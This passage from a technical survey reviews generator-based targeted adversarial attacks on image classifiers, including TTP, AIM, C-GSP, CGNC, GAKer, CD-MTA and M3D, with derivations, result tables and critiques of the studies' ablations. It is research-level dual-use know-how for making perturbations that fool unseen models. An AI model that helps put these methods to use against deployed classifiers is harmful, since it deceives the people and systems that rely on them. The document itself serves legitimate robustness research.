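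$$\mu = \frac{\mu_t - A\mu_s}{2}$$

The best classifier for two such classes assigns an image $f$ to the target if $f^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu > 0$. The attacker wants the change that raises this score most, subject to a limit on its total length. The score is linear in $f$, so its gradient is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ everywhere, and the best change points in that direction. Undoing the rescaling gives the perturbation for an image $x_s$:

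$$\delta = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}}{2\lambda}\Big[A^{-1}\big(A(x_s-\mu_s)+\mu_t\big) - x_s\Big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ depends on the budget. Feng and colleagues point to the expression $A(x_s-\mu_s)+\mu_t$, which looks just like their pattern injection. The expression subtracts the source mean, rescales to the spread of the target class, and adds the target mean.

However, the input cancels. Since $A^{-1}A(x_s-\mu_s)$ is simply $x_s-\mu_s$, the bracket contains $x_s$ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

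$$\delta = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}}{2\lambda}\big(A^{-1}\mu_t - \mu_s\big)$$

For example, a pixel might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the source class, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in the target class. If its value is 3, the injection gives 2 × (3 − 2) + 6 = 8. Dividing by 2 and subtracting the original 3 leaves 1. If its value is 1, the injection gives 2 × (1 − 2) + 6 = 4. Dividing by 2 and subtracting the original 1 also leaves 1.

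The best perturbation in this model is thus the difference between the scaled class means, which is the same for every source image. This supports the idea of a class pattern, which the finished generator also stores in its prototype, but it does not support kernels that adapt to each image. The model also cannot explain transfer, because it has only one classifier instead of a separate surrogate and victim.

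Another weakness of the proof is that it multiplies only the source images by $A$, which a real classifier could not do without already knowing each image's class. If the two classes have different spreads, the best boundary between them is generally curved, and the best perturbation depends on the image. The cancellation therefore results from the simplification, and the proof does not show whether adaptation helps against real networks.

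### A guiding photograph as a second input

Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, give the generator a second input, a guiding photograph of the target class. Their semantic injection module, which appears in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues as SIM, resizes this photograph to match a layer's feature maps. Convolutions then turn it into a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$, which change the features $f$ to

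$$f' = (1+\alpha)\,f + \beta$$

The scale and shift can vary by position, whereas the pattern prototype has one pair of values for a whole channel. The generator can therefore use the guiding photograph's layout as well as its general style. The scale and shift also depend on the photograph, so the attacker has to supply a photograph for every attack, though it need not come from the training set.

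The first of two losses compares logits. If $a'$, $a$ and $a_g$ are the surrogate's logits for the perturbed image, the original and the guiding photograph, it is

$$\tfrac12\,\|a'-a_g\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\max\big(0,\ m-\|a'-a\|\big)^2$$

The first term pulls the perturbed image towards the guiding photograph, and the second pushes it away from the original until the distance reaches a margin $m$. Li and colleagues set $m$ to 0.2, which is very small for logits. In the earlier example, where the logits for dog, cat and fire truck went from 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 5, the distance is about 4.6. The second term would have been zero for almost all of that change, so the first term provides nearly all the guidance.

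The second loss uses features from a middle layer of the surrogate. It is the cosine similarity between the perturbed image's features and the original's, minus the similarity between the perturbed image's features and the guiding photograph's. If these similarities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss falls from 0.8 to −0.5. Li and colleagues added it because logits are closely tied to the surrogate's decision boundary.

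In principle, AIM's generator can learn to match the particular fire truck in the guiding photograph, while TTP's can only learn to match an average of the target photographs.

### AIM's results

Li and colleagues trained generators for three target classes: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. The table shows targeted transfer rates, in per cent, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The last three victims are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn relations between them instead of relying mainly on convolutions.

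| Victim | TTP | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.29 | 87.35 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.13 | 82.15 |
| VGG-16 | 29.87 | 75.11 |
| Inception-v3 | 24.56 | 54.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.50 | 25.23 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.28 | 8.24 |
| Swin-B | 11.71 | 29.38 |

Across all nine victims, AIM averages 57% and TTP 37%. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the averages are 57% and 34%. AIM beats TTP by only a few points on victims similar to the surrogate and by much more on the others, as expected if AIM reduces overfitting to the surrogate.

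The size of the gain is doubtful, however, because TTP did much better when Feng and colleagues trained it against ResNet-152. VGG-16 then classified 62.8% of images as the target class and Inception-v3 62.0%, more than twice the rates in the table. With that VGG-16 result as the baseline, AIM's lead would be 12 points instead of 45. The target classes were partly different, which might explain some of the discrepancy. Li and colleagues also trained their own generators for one epoch but do not report how long they trained the baselines.

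The ablation suggests that the feature loss matters most. The averages below are for ResNet-152 and include the surrogate. The two baselines do not use the module.

| Method | Average rate (%) |
|---|---|
| AIM, logit loss only | 16.51 |
| AIM, feature loss only | 42.08 |
| AIM, both losses | 61.51 |
| CDA | 39.34 |
| TTP | 42.61 |

With only the logit loss, AIM does far worse than either baseline, so the module does not produce good transfer by itself. With only the feature loss, it matches TTP, which contradicts TTAA's claim that inner features alone do not trigger the target class.

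Li and colleagues did not test their losses without the module, although this would be easy, since a loss can use a target photograph that the generator does not receive. The module more than doubles the number of weights in the generator, so some of the gain may come from the larger network. It also raises the time per image from 3.0 to 7.8 milliseconds.

In a test with "great grey owl" as the target, randomly chosen guiding photographs gave an average rate of 57.2%. Two photographs that Li and colleagues picked by hand gave 62.6% and 65.1%. They also picked photographs using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The best and worst matches both gave about 51%, which is lower than random choice.

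If the attacker uses one hand-picked photograph for every attack, as seems to be the case here, the scale and shift are constants for the target class, and the module works much like the pattern prototype. This beat choosing the photograph at random, which suggests that a good class pattern helps more than varied guiding photographs.

### Perturbations without the photograph

If a generator has learned a class pattern, other models should recognise the pattern on its own. Zhao and colleagues gave classifiers the perturbations from TTP and M3D without the photographs. The table compares the percentage of these perturbations that victim models assigned to the target class with the usual percentage for perturbed photographs.

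| Surrogate | Victim | TTP, alone | TTP, on photographs | M3D, alone | M3D, on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 9.4 | 48.3 | 28.2 | 80.5 |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | 10.6 | 47.1 | 17.6 | 81.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 19.4 | 61.8 | 42.5 | 93.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 16.2 | 69.6 | 31.6 | 95.2 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 25.0 | 79.0 | 45.6 | 92.2 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 34.0 | 84.4 | 53.7 | 95.4 |

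Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the perturbations carry information about the target class that other models can use. Patterns that victim models more often classify as the target when shown alone also tend to transfer better when added to photographs, and M3D beats TTP on both measures for every pair.

But the perturbations are far less successful alone than on photographs. One possible reason is that they work partly by changing features already present in the photograph. Another is that the test stretches them to the full range of pixel values, which multiplies their contrast by about eight, and replaces the photograph with plain grey. Attacks with similar success rates on photographs can also have different rates when their perturbations are tested alone. M3D from VGG-19 to ResNet-50 has a rate of 81% on photographs and TTP from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121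 has 84%, but M3D's rate alone is only half of TTP's.

A generator can learn such a pattern without target photographs. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on their generator, which learns from labels. They made 1,000 perturbations with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and gave the perturbations alone to other models. The average probability of the target class was 0.46 on DenseNet-201, 0.44 on Inception-v4 and 0.35 on ResNet-152, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from MIM, the iterative attack. Training across many images therefore seems to produce class patterns even when the generator learns only from the surrogate's score for the label, though target photographs may improve the patterns.

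Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They ran VGG-19 separately on an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, then measured how closely the logits for the sum correlated with those for each part. With a targeted universal perturbation for "sea lion", the logits for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and almost not at all with those for the image, so the image acted like noise added to a sea lion pattern. When they used an iterative attack on a single image instead, the perturbation behaved like noise and produced sea lion features only in combination with that image.

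This fits the difference between generators and MIM. A pattern that has to work on thousands of photographs can't rely on the details of any one of them, so it has to contain the target features itself. However, the main examples use one photograph and one target class, and Zhang and colleagues did not test generators that take the photograph as input.

### The same pattern for every image

Baluja and Fischer noticed in 2017 that generators often produce nearly the same pattern for every image. *NAT* reports the same for untargeted generators that attack the features of one layer. In VGG-16, one such generator strongly changed only one of 512 channels and barely changed 424 others. The most affected channels all responded to circular textures, and the perturbations consisted of circles.

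According to *NAT*, this hurts transfer because the attack depends on how strongly the victim responds to that one texture. *NAT* instead trains a separate generator for each of many channels. The best of these, chosen with the help of another model, changed the predictions of 16 convolutional networks on 84.0% of images on average, compared with 71.5% for the earlier generator. Because this generator also attacks only one channel, the gain shows that the choice of pattern matters, but not that a generator needs a different pattern for each image.

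There is some evidence that targeted perturbations transfer better when they work on many images. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) added perturbations made for single images to other images and counted how often the surrogate, DenseNet-121, still predicted the target. They compared a plain iterative attack with a version known to transfer better, which uses momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients. The second attack's perturbations worked on more images in every case.

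Two attacks are too few to establish a general relationship, so Wei and colleagues also tried to produce the effect deliberately. They required each perturbation to work on both the whole image and enlarged random crops of it, and to produce similar features in each case. This improved on the best earlier iterative attacks by 12%. Random crops also add variety to the training signal, as random resizing does, so universality may not be the only reason for the gain.

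Adapting the perturbation to each image helps on the surrogate. When Poursaeed and colleagues made their generator universal by feeding it a fixed random pattern instead of the photograph, its success on the surrogate was much lower. But part of the gain from adapting could be specific to the surrogate, and that part would not transfer to other models.

Feng and colleagues argue that their generator adapts to its input, citing pictures in which the perturbation is concentrated on the main object. They do not report a more direct test, which would be to add each perturbation to a different photograph and measure the transfer rate again. If the rate hardly changed, the adaptive kernels would be contributing little to transfer.

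## One generator for many target classes

Most of the generators described so far serve one target class each, and the 1,000 that TTP needs for all ImageNet classes would take up about 31 gigabytes. A conditional generator avoids this by taking the target as a second input, so one network can serve many classes.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) estimated training time on one Nvidia 4090 graphics card in *Any Target Can be Offense*, assuming that the 1,000 classes arrive in five batches of 200. C-GSP and ESMA, two conditional generators that take a class label as input, then need a new training run for each batch. GAKer, the paper's own method, takes a photograph of the target and trains only once.

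| Method | Training runs | Epochs per run | Hours per epoch | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 1,000 | 1 | 13.1 | 13,100 |
| ESMA | 5 | 20 | 6.8 | 680 |
| C-GSP | 5 | 20 | 3.7 | 370 |
| GAKer | 1 | 20 | 6.6 | 132 |

Covering 1,000 target classes would take 18 months of training with TTP and five and a half days with GAKer. But GAKer trains on only 200 of those classes and has far lower success on the other 800, so the two training times are not directly comparable.

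### Class labels

Training a conditional generator differs from the usual loop in one step. For every image $x$, the attacker also draws a random target class $c$, and the loss uses that class:

$$\min_G\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_s(x+G(x,c)),\,c\big)\Big]$$

The generator might receive a photograph of a dog with the target class "fire truck" in one batch and "sea lion" in another. Its weights are the same both times, so the difference between the two perturbations has to come from the target class.

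In C-GSP (Yang et al.), the generator's second input is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the target class's position and 0s elsewhere. A small mapping network turns it into a shorter vector, which the generator appends to the image's feature maps as extra channels, repeating it at every position. The loss is cross-entropy on the target label.

C-GSP also replaces clipping with a smooth limit, $\delta = \epsilon \tanh(f)$, where $f$ is the network's raw output. With a budget of 16, a raw output of 1 changes a pixel by 12.2, and an output of 2 changes it by 15.4. The slope never reaches zero, so some gradient still flows back to the generator through every pixel.

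With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, one C-GSP generator for eight classes reached the target on 51.1% of images, averaged over six victim models. Eight separate CDA generators averaged 45.1%. The smooth limit alone raised CDA's rates by 4 to 13 points on five of the victims, so this comparison doesn't establish that sharing a network helps transfer.

To cover all 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues trained 20 generators on 50 classes each, because success fell as they gave a single generator more classes. They attribute this drop to the generator's limited capacity. The 20 generators' success rate averaged 29.1% across the six victim models, while no iterative attack in the comparison averaged more than 2.5%.

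Which classes share a generator also matters. Yang and colleagues represent each class by its weights in the surrogate's last layer and choose groups in which these weights differ as much as possible. Generators for groups of similar classes trained more slowly and transferred worse. Similar classes need similar patterns, so the generator has to learn the small differences that make the surrogate predict one class rather than the other, and those differences may well be specific to the surrogate.

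### Text embeddings

A one-hot vector contains no information about what a fire truck looks like. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with text. Its method, CGNC, inserts the class name into the phrase "a photo of a …" and passes the result through CLIP's text encoder, which returns 512 numbers. Because CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, these numbers reflect how the class looks and which other classes it resembles.

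The text enters the generator through both the encoder and the decoder. A small network compresses the text embedding from 512 numbers to 16, which the encoder adds as extra channels at several stages. The decoder receives the full embedding through cross-attention, a layer that normally lets each position in the image draw on the most relevant parts of another input. If each image attends only to its own class embedding, the layer has nothing to select from and adds the same transformed vector at every position.

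The loss is still cross-entropy on the surrogate's output. It does not use CLIP, so it does not reward perturbations that CLIP would classify as a fire truck.

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CGNC raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 from C-GSP's 64.2% to 85.7%. Fang and colleagues report that CGNC beats C-GSP by an average of 17.9 points with this surrogate and 10.1 with Inception-v3. However, for two of the six victim models, they list lower C-GSP rates than Yang and colleagues published. With the originally published rates, the average lead falls to 11.4 points for ResNet-152 and 1.7 for Inception-v3.

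In the ablation, little of the gain comes from the text. The averages below are over four victim models (VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201), with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| Generator | Average rate (%) |
|---|---|
| C-GSP | 47.4 |
| CGNC with one-hot labels, no cross-attention | 57.4 |
| CGNC with CLIP text, no cross-attention | 59.2 |
| Full CGNC | 65.4 |

Replacing the label with text adds less than 2 points, and cross-attention adds 6. The largest gain, 10 points, comes without any text input, presumably from other changes such as training on augmented copies. Fang and colleagues did not test cross-attention with one-hot labels, so the gain from cross-attention might not depend on CLIP either.

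Fang and colleagues also specialised the finished generator by training it for five more epochs on a single class, with random patches of the perturbation removed. The average on six victim models rose from 52.8% to 70.0% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and from 58.4% to 68.8% with ResNet-152. Training one generator for even eight classes therefore seems to reduce transfer somewhat, although removing patches also contributed to the gain. Without patch removal, further training helped some classes very little and made others worse, which they attribute to overfitting.

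### Features of a target photograph

GAKer replaces the class description with a photograph. The surrogate, with its final classification layer removed, turns the photograph into a list of features, and small added layers feed these features into every block of the generator. AIM uses its guiding photograph in a similar way, but GAKer trains one network on 200 classes and then applies it to other classes.

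The loss has no class label. It uses the cosine distance $D$, which is one minus the cosine similarity. For the features (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Doubling either list leaves it unchanged. If $\phi$ stands for the surrogate's features, $x'$ for the perturbed image and $x_t$ for the target photograph, the full loss is

$$D\big(\phi(x'),\phi(x_t)\big) + 0.5\,D\big(\phi(x'-x),\phi(x_t)\big)$$

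The second term applies to the perturbation without the photograph, so it directly trains the generator to produce patterns that a classifier recognises on their own. Zhao and colleagues measured this property in TTP and M3D.

Sun and colleagues compared GAKer with TTP on ten classes from GAKer's training set, using ten TTP generators trained for each surrogate. The table gives averages over seven victim models, including two vision transformers and CLIP.

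| Surrogate | TTP (%) | GAKer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 60.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| VGG-19 | 28.2 | 15.8 |

Relative to TTP, GAKer does worst with VGG-19, the surrogate that earlier generators overfitted most. If including a target photograph in the input made the generator less dependent on the surrogate, it should have helped here. GAKer's features come from the surrogate, so a poor surrogate harms both the generator's input and its training loss.

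In ablations of the training data, Sun and colleagues found that choosing 200 dissimilar classes instead of random ones raised success on ResNet-152 by 16.5 points, in line with Yang and colleagues' result on grouping. Training on the clearest 325 photographs per class also worked slightly better than training on all 1,300. No test gives the same network a label instead of the photograph, so the nearest comparison is with ESMA, which takes a label. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ESMA averaged 56.5% success on the seven victims and GAKer averaged 53.3%. The two were about equal with VGG-19, and GAKer was far ahead with DenseNet-121.

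### A two-dimensional target

Labels, text embeddings and GAKer's features are all vectors that don't record where anything is in an image. In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that this loses visual detail, which the generator replaces with details specific to the surrogate. They observed that C-GSP and CGNC perturbations targeting the class "barometer" lacked the pointer and scale markings.

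TGAF gives a text description of the target class to Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model. It takes the model's internal representation, a stack of four 64 by 64 grids, before the model turns it into a picture. The attacker computes this once for each class and saves it. Convolutions and attention layers then combine the grids with the source image's features. The attention layers can use different parts of the grids for different parts of the image, which a single text embedding does not allow.

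The loss is again cross-entropy on the target label. During training, TGAF also divides the perturbation into a 3 by 3 grid of unevenly sized blocks and sets two random blocks to zero, similar to TTAA's random perturbation dropping.

TGAF beats CGNC by an average of 16.1 points on six convolutional victim models when the surrogate is Inception-v3 and by 5.9 points when it is ResNet-152. Liu, Peng and colleagues put CLIP's text embedding into the same network to isolate the effect of the two-dimensional target.

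| Surrogate | CGNC (%) | TGAF with CLIP text (%) | TGAF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 52.8 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.4 | 59.9 | 64.3 |

The grids add 6.3 points with Inception-v3 and 4.3 with ResNet-152. With Inception-v3, most of the lead over CGNC comes from the rest of the method. The masking matters at least as much as the target's form. Replacing TGAF's masking with CGNC's lowers the score by 9.2 points with Inception-v3, and removing masking entirely lowers it by 4.3 with ResNet-152. In the version published at AAAI in 2026, Liu, Peng and colleagues also removed the attention layers, which lowered the average from 64.3% to 52.2%. How the network uses the description therefore seems to matter more than what the description contains.

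### Classes the generator has never seen

A conditional generator can overfit to the target classes it was trained on. It may learn one fixed pattern for each and fail on any other class, even when it attacks the surrogate. In tests by Sun and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, C-GSP reached the target on 87.1% of images for the 200 classes it had trained on. For the other 800, the rate was 0.05%, which is no better than guessing.

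For C-GSP, this follows from the one-hot input, which gives each class its own column of weights in the first layer of the mapping network. The column for an unseen class is multiplied by zero throughout training, so training gives it no information about that class.

On the surrogate, GAKer reached the target on 96.6% of images for seen classes and 41.7% for unseen ones. Its average success on the seven victim models was 53.3% for seen classes and 12.8% for unseen ones. (The paper's text gives 41.69% as the rate on VGG-19, but its table lists 26.02%.) Training on more classes helps up to a point. Success on unseen classes was low with 10 or 50 training classes and reached 49.5% on the surrogate with 500.

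Sun and colleagues also asked two vision-language models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, whether the perturbed images contained the unseen target class. Qwen-VL answered yes for 52.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of clean images. This test is easier for an attack to pass than classification, because the model can report both the target and the original object. Qwen-VL still recognised the original object in about two thirds of the images.

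Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, argue that GAKer's 800 "unseen" classes are not really unseen, because GAKer runs the target photograph through a surrogate trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The surrogate's features already separate those 800 classes. Their method, the Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA), passes the source and target photographs through an encoder that trains with the generator. The target's features set a scale and a shift at every position of the source's feature maps. Once trained, the generator no longer uses the surrogate.

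The main loss is the cosine distance between the perturbed image and the target photograph, measured on 14 by 14 feature maps from a middle layer of the surrogate. It compares the two images position by position, so if the target photograph has a fire truck on the left, the perturbed image has to produce fire-truck features on the left. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, makes the generator's own encoder produce similar features for the two images.

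The table shows the rates for the 800 unseen classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, in per cent.

| Victim | C-GSP | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 0.05 | 2.45 | 41.69 | 63.31 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.14 | 1.66 | 23.05 | 56.90 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.06 | 2.09 | 23.80 | 34.64 |
| VGG-19 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 26.02 | 33.40 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 5.85 | 7.04 |
| DeiT (a vision transformer) | 0.06 | 0.23 | 4.99 | 15.09 |

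CGNC fails on the 800 unseen classes even though CLIP has a meaningful embedding for nearly any class name, including theirs. A generator trained on only 200 embeddings evidently does not learn to generalize to others, because the loss only requires it to distinguish those 200 classes.

The ablations also suggest that the choice of loss matters. When Gonçalves and colleagues moved the main loss from the 14 by 14 layer to deeper layers or to the logits, success on unseen classes fell. They suggest that deeper layers are more specific to the classes in the data set. Without the main loss, the attack failed completely. The second loss added at most about 2 points on six convolutional victim models, but 5 and 7 points on two transformers.

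To measure overfitting to seen classes, Gonçalves and colleagues made 40,000 perturbed images with each method, using only unseen targets, and examined those that a victim model misclassified. The victim assigned about 30% of these images to one of the 200 seen classes for CGNC and GAKer, compared with about 20% for random noise. CD-MTA's share was close to that of random noise, and they conclude that it does not overfit to the seen classes.

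The comparison may make CD-MTA look less biased towards seen classes than it is. If the misclassified images include successful attacks, a higher success rate lowers the share that goes to seen classes, because the successes all land in unseen classes. Suppose a third of the misclassified images reach their target and 30% of the rest go to seen classes. The overall share is then 20%, the same as for noise, even though the failures lean towards seen classes as much as CGNC's or GAKer's do. Counting only the failures would show whether CD-MTA is actually less biased.

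### Shared training data

Gonçalves and colleagues argue more broadly that published transfer rates overstate the threat to private models, such as those trained on medical or financial records. CDA and TTP count as cross-domain attacks because their source images can be paintings or comics, but the surrogate and the victims were all trained on ImageNet, which also supplied TTP's target photographs. An attacker who faces a private model has neither its training images nor a surrogate trained on them.

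The generator was trained with an ImageNet surrogate and tested against classifiers trained on seven other data sets. The attacker needs only one photograph of the target, and the photograph does not have to come from the victim's training set. The table gives the targeted transfer rates, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Where there were three victims, it gives a range.

| Victim's data set | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
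|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 0.5 | 0.9–1.1 | 8.4–10.7 |
| Aircraft | 1.7–1.8 | 0.7–1.2 | 10.5–21.1 |
| Cars | 0.6 | 0.2–0.5 | 8.9–17.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| STL-10 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.9 | 2.0 | 19.3 |

CD-MTA clearly works on birds, aircraft and cars, where a random guess would rarely be right. The last three data sets have ten classes each, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. CD-MTA is barely above that on CIFAR-10 and below it on STL-10, so the claim that it remains effective on all seven data sets is overstated.

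The drop from unseen ImageNet classes to other data sets fits the argument about shared training data, but the data sets also differ in other ways. Telling 200 bird species apart is harder than telling a dog from a fire truck, so a perturbation has to be more precise to make the victim predict the target species. CD-MTA's surrogate was also trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so even the 800 "unseen" classes shaped the features used in its loss. A cleaner test would compare two victims with the same architecture and classes, one trained on the surrogate's images and the other on different images.

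CD-MTA may also take less time to train. Gonçalves and colleagues report that training for 200 classes took 72.5 hours with CD-MTA, 205 with GAKer and 277 with CGNC. They say every method processes 65,000 pairs of images per epoch, yet an epoch took 1.45 hours for CD-MTA and 27.7 for CGNC. Differences between the networks alone can't easily explain a nineteenfold gap, so the epochs may not have been the same size.

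### A target without any classes

A victim's classes may not exist yet when the attacker trains the generator. Many developers download a public encoder, a network that turns images into features, and train a small classifier on top of it for their own task. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, attack the encoder without knowing the task. They pick one "threat image" $x_t$ and train a generator with the loss

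$$2\,\|E(x') - E(x_t)\|_2 + \|x' - x\|_2$$

where $E$ is the encoder. If the features of the perturbed image match those of the threat image, any classifier that uses only these features will give both the same label. The threat image appears only in the loss, as in TTP, so each generator serves a single target.

Lei and colleagues tested ten ResNet-18 encoders, all trained on CIFAR-10. On average, the attack reached the target on 61% to 100% of images, depending on the data sets. These results are white-box for the encoder, because the victim uses the same encoder the attacker trained against. The attacker lacks access only to the classifier on top.

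They also transferred attacks between encoders trained in different ways. Attacks made on each of four source encoders succeeded on the eight others at average rates between 56% and 81%, but the rates for individual pairs ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%. When encoders share an architecture and training images, the training method alone can determine whether an attack transfers. The objection about shared data applies here too, and the paper gives no value for the perturbation budget, so these rates are not comparable with those of other generators.

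Cosine distance, which GAKer and CD-MTA use, gave 100% success on some encoders and 0% on others, while the straight-line distance in the formula above worked on all of them. Cosine distance ignores the size of the features, which a classifier on top of the encoder may depend on.

### Transfer or coverage

When the set of target classes is fixed, a generator can do no more with a richer description of each class than with a label. CGNC uses one text embedding per class and TGAF uses one stack of grids per class, and both are fixed before training starts. A network with one-hot inputs could store the same numbers in its weights and learn to use them in the same way. The richer description can only make training easier, for instance by giving similar classes similar inputs from the start.

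Training still seems to benefit somewhat from a richer target. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, replacing CLIP text with TGAF's grids raised success by 1.2 points on the surrogate and 6.3 on the victims, narrowing the gap between them from about 34 points to 29. This is the best evidence that a richer target reduces dependence on the surrogate, but the effect is modest. C-GSP, CGNC and TGAF all still learn from a class-boundary signal.

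For new classes, the description is essential because the generator has no other information about the target. GAKer and CD-MTA show that one network can then target classes outside its training set, but their success still depends heavily on the victim model. CD-MTA's success rate for unseen classes is 63% on ResNet-50, 57% on the closely related ResNet-152, and 7% on Inception-v3.

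## Training against more than one surrogate

Training a generator to mislead several surrogates at once discourages patterns that work on only one of them. The simplest way to do this is to add together the losses from a group of frozen surrogates, called a fixed ensemble.

### Four networks from one family

Naseer and colleagues trained TTP against three ensembles of four networks each: VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19; ResNet-18, 50, 101 and 152; and DenseNet-121, 161, 169 and 201. Training against the four VGG networks instead of VGG-19 alone raised the targeted transfer rate on ResNet-50 from 45.87% to 71.68%, and on ResNet-152 from 27.18% to 50.78%. The success rate on VGG-19 fell by only about 1 percentage point, to 97.34%.

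A rough picture of why this works splits each surrogate's gradient into three parts:

$$g_k = s + f + r_k$$

Here $s$ is the part that nearly all classifiers share, $f$ is the part that only one family shares, and $r_k$ is peculiar to network $k$. The average over $K$ surrogates is

$$\bar g = s + f + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

If the parts $r_k$ are equally long and at right angles to each other, their average is $1/\sqrt{K}$ as long as each one. Averaging over four surrogates therefore halves the model-specific part and leaves $f$ at full length. When the surrogates are all VGG networks, averaging does not remove quirks caused by design features they share, such as the lack of skip connections.

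The results are consistent with this. A generator trained against the four VGG networks made Wide ResNet-50-2 predict the target class on only 48% of images, about half its success rate on VGG-19. On DenseNet-121, which is neither a VGG nor a ResNet, a generator trained against a single ResNet-50 succeeded on 82% of images, compared with 71% for the one trained against all four VGG networks.

Naseer and colleagues did not mix architecture families, so their experiments do not show whether one VGG, one ResNet and one DenseNet would work better than four networks of the same kind. The picture suggests the mixed set would work better, because averaging across families also shrinks $f$.

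### The M3D error bound

M3D (Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy) starts from one pretrained network and changes it during training, so it does not need several. Zhao and colleagues derive the method from an upper bound on how badly a targeted attack can do on an unseen victim model.

Let $h_b$ be the victim, $h_s$ the surrogate, and $f_t$ a rule that labels every image as the target class. $E(h,h')$ is the expected difference between two classifiers on perturbed images, and $\hat E$ is the average difference on a sample of them. With high probability,

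$$E(h_b,f_t)\ \le\ \hat E(h_s,f_t)\ +\ \sup_{h,h'\in H}\hat E(h,h')\ +\ \Omega$$

The left side is the attack's error on the victim, and the first term on the right is its error on the surrogate. The second term is the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in $H$, the set of classifiers that do well on the ordinary task. The term $\Omega$ accounts for the finite sample.

The proof has three steps:

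1. If the victim does not output the target class, then either the surrogate does not output it, or the two models disagree. So $E(h_b,f_t) \le E(h_s,f_t) + E(h_s,h_b)$.
2. The attacker cannot measure $E(h_s,h_b)$, but both models are in $H$, so it is at most the largest disagreement between any two members.
3. A standard result from learning theory replaces the expected values with sample averages, at the cost of $\Omega$.

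For example, if the attack fails on the surrogate for 2% of images and no two classifiers disagree on more than 10% of them, it fails on the victim for at most 12% plus $\Omega$. Zhao and colleagues point out that most earlier attacks reduce only the first term.

### Two surrogates that keep changing

M3D reduces the second term by training the generator against two surrogates, $D_1$ and $D_2$, that learn to disagree. It uses three losses, each averaged over a batch:

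$$\mathcal{L}_a = \mathrm{CE}\big(D_1(x'),t\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(D_2(x'),t\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \big\|D_1(x')-D_2(x')\big\|_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \mathrm{CE}\big(D_1(x),y\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(D_2(x),y\big)$$

The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_a$ is low when both surrogates assign the perturbed image to the target. The discrepancy loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ measures how far apart their outputs are, and the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when both still label the clean image correctly. For each batch, M3D

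1. perturbs the images with the generator, then smooths and clips them as TTP does;
2. freezes the surrogates and updates the generator to lower $\mathcal{L}_a + \mathcal{L}_d$;
3. freezes the generator and updates the surrogates to lower $\mathcal{L}_c - \mathcal{L}_d$.

Suppose $D_1$ gives a perturbed dog image probabilities of 0.90 for fire truck, 0.01 for garbage truck and 0.09 for dog, while $D_2$ gives 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. The discrepancy is 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.26 = 0.60, and the attack loss is 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62. If an update moves $D_2$ to 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, the discrepancy rises to 1.40, which lowers the surrogates' loss as long as they still classify clean images correctly. The generator's loss, the sum of the discrepancy and the attack loss, rises from 1.22 to 3.11, so the generator must now learn a perturbation that also works on the new $D_2$.

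Without the classification loss, the surrogates could disagree by becoming useless classifiers. This loss requires the true label of every source image, so M3D could not train on unlabelled paintings. Unlike TTP, it does not need photographs of the target class.

Both surrogates come from the same pretrained network. Identical copies would always give the same outputs, so Zhao and colleagues first train one copy a little further on ImageNet, for a single batch in the released code.

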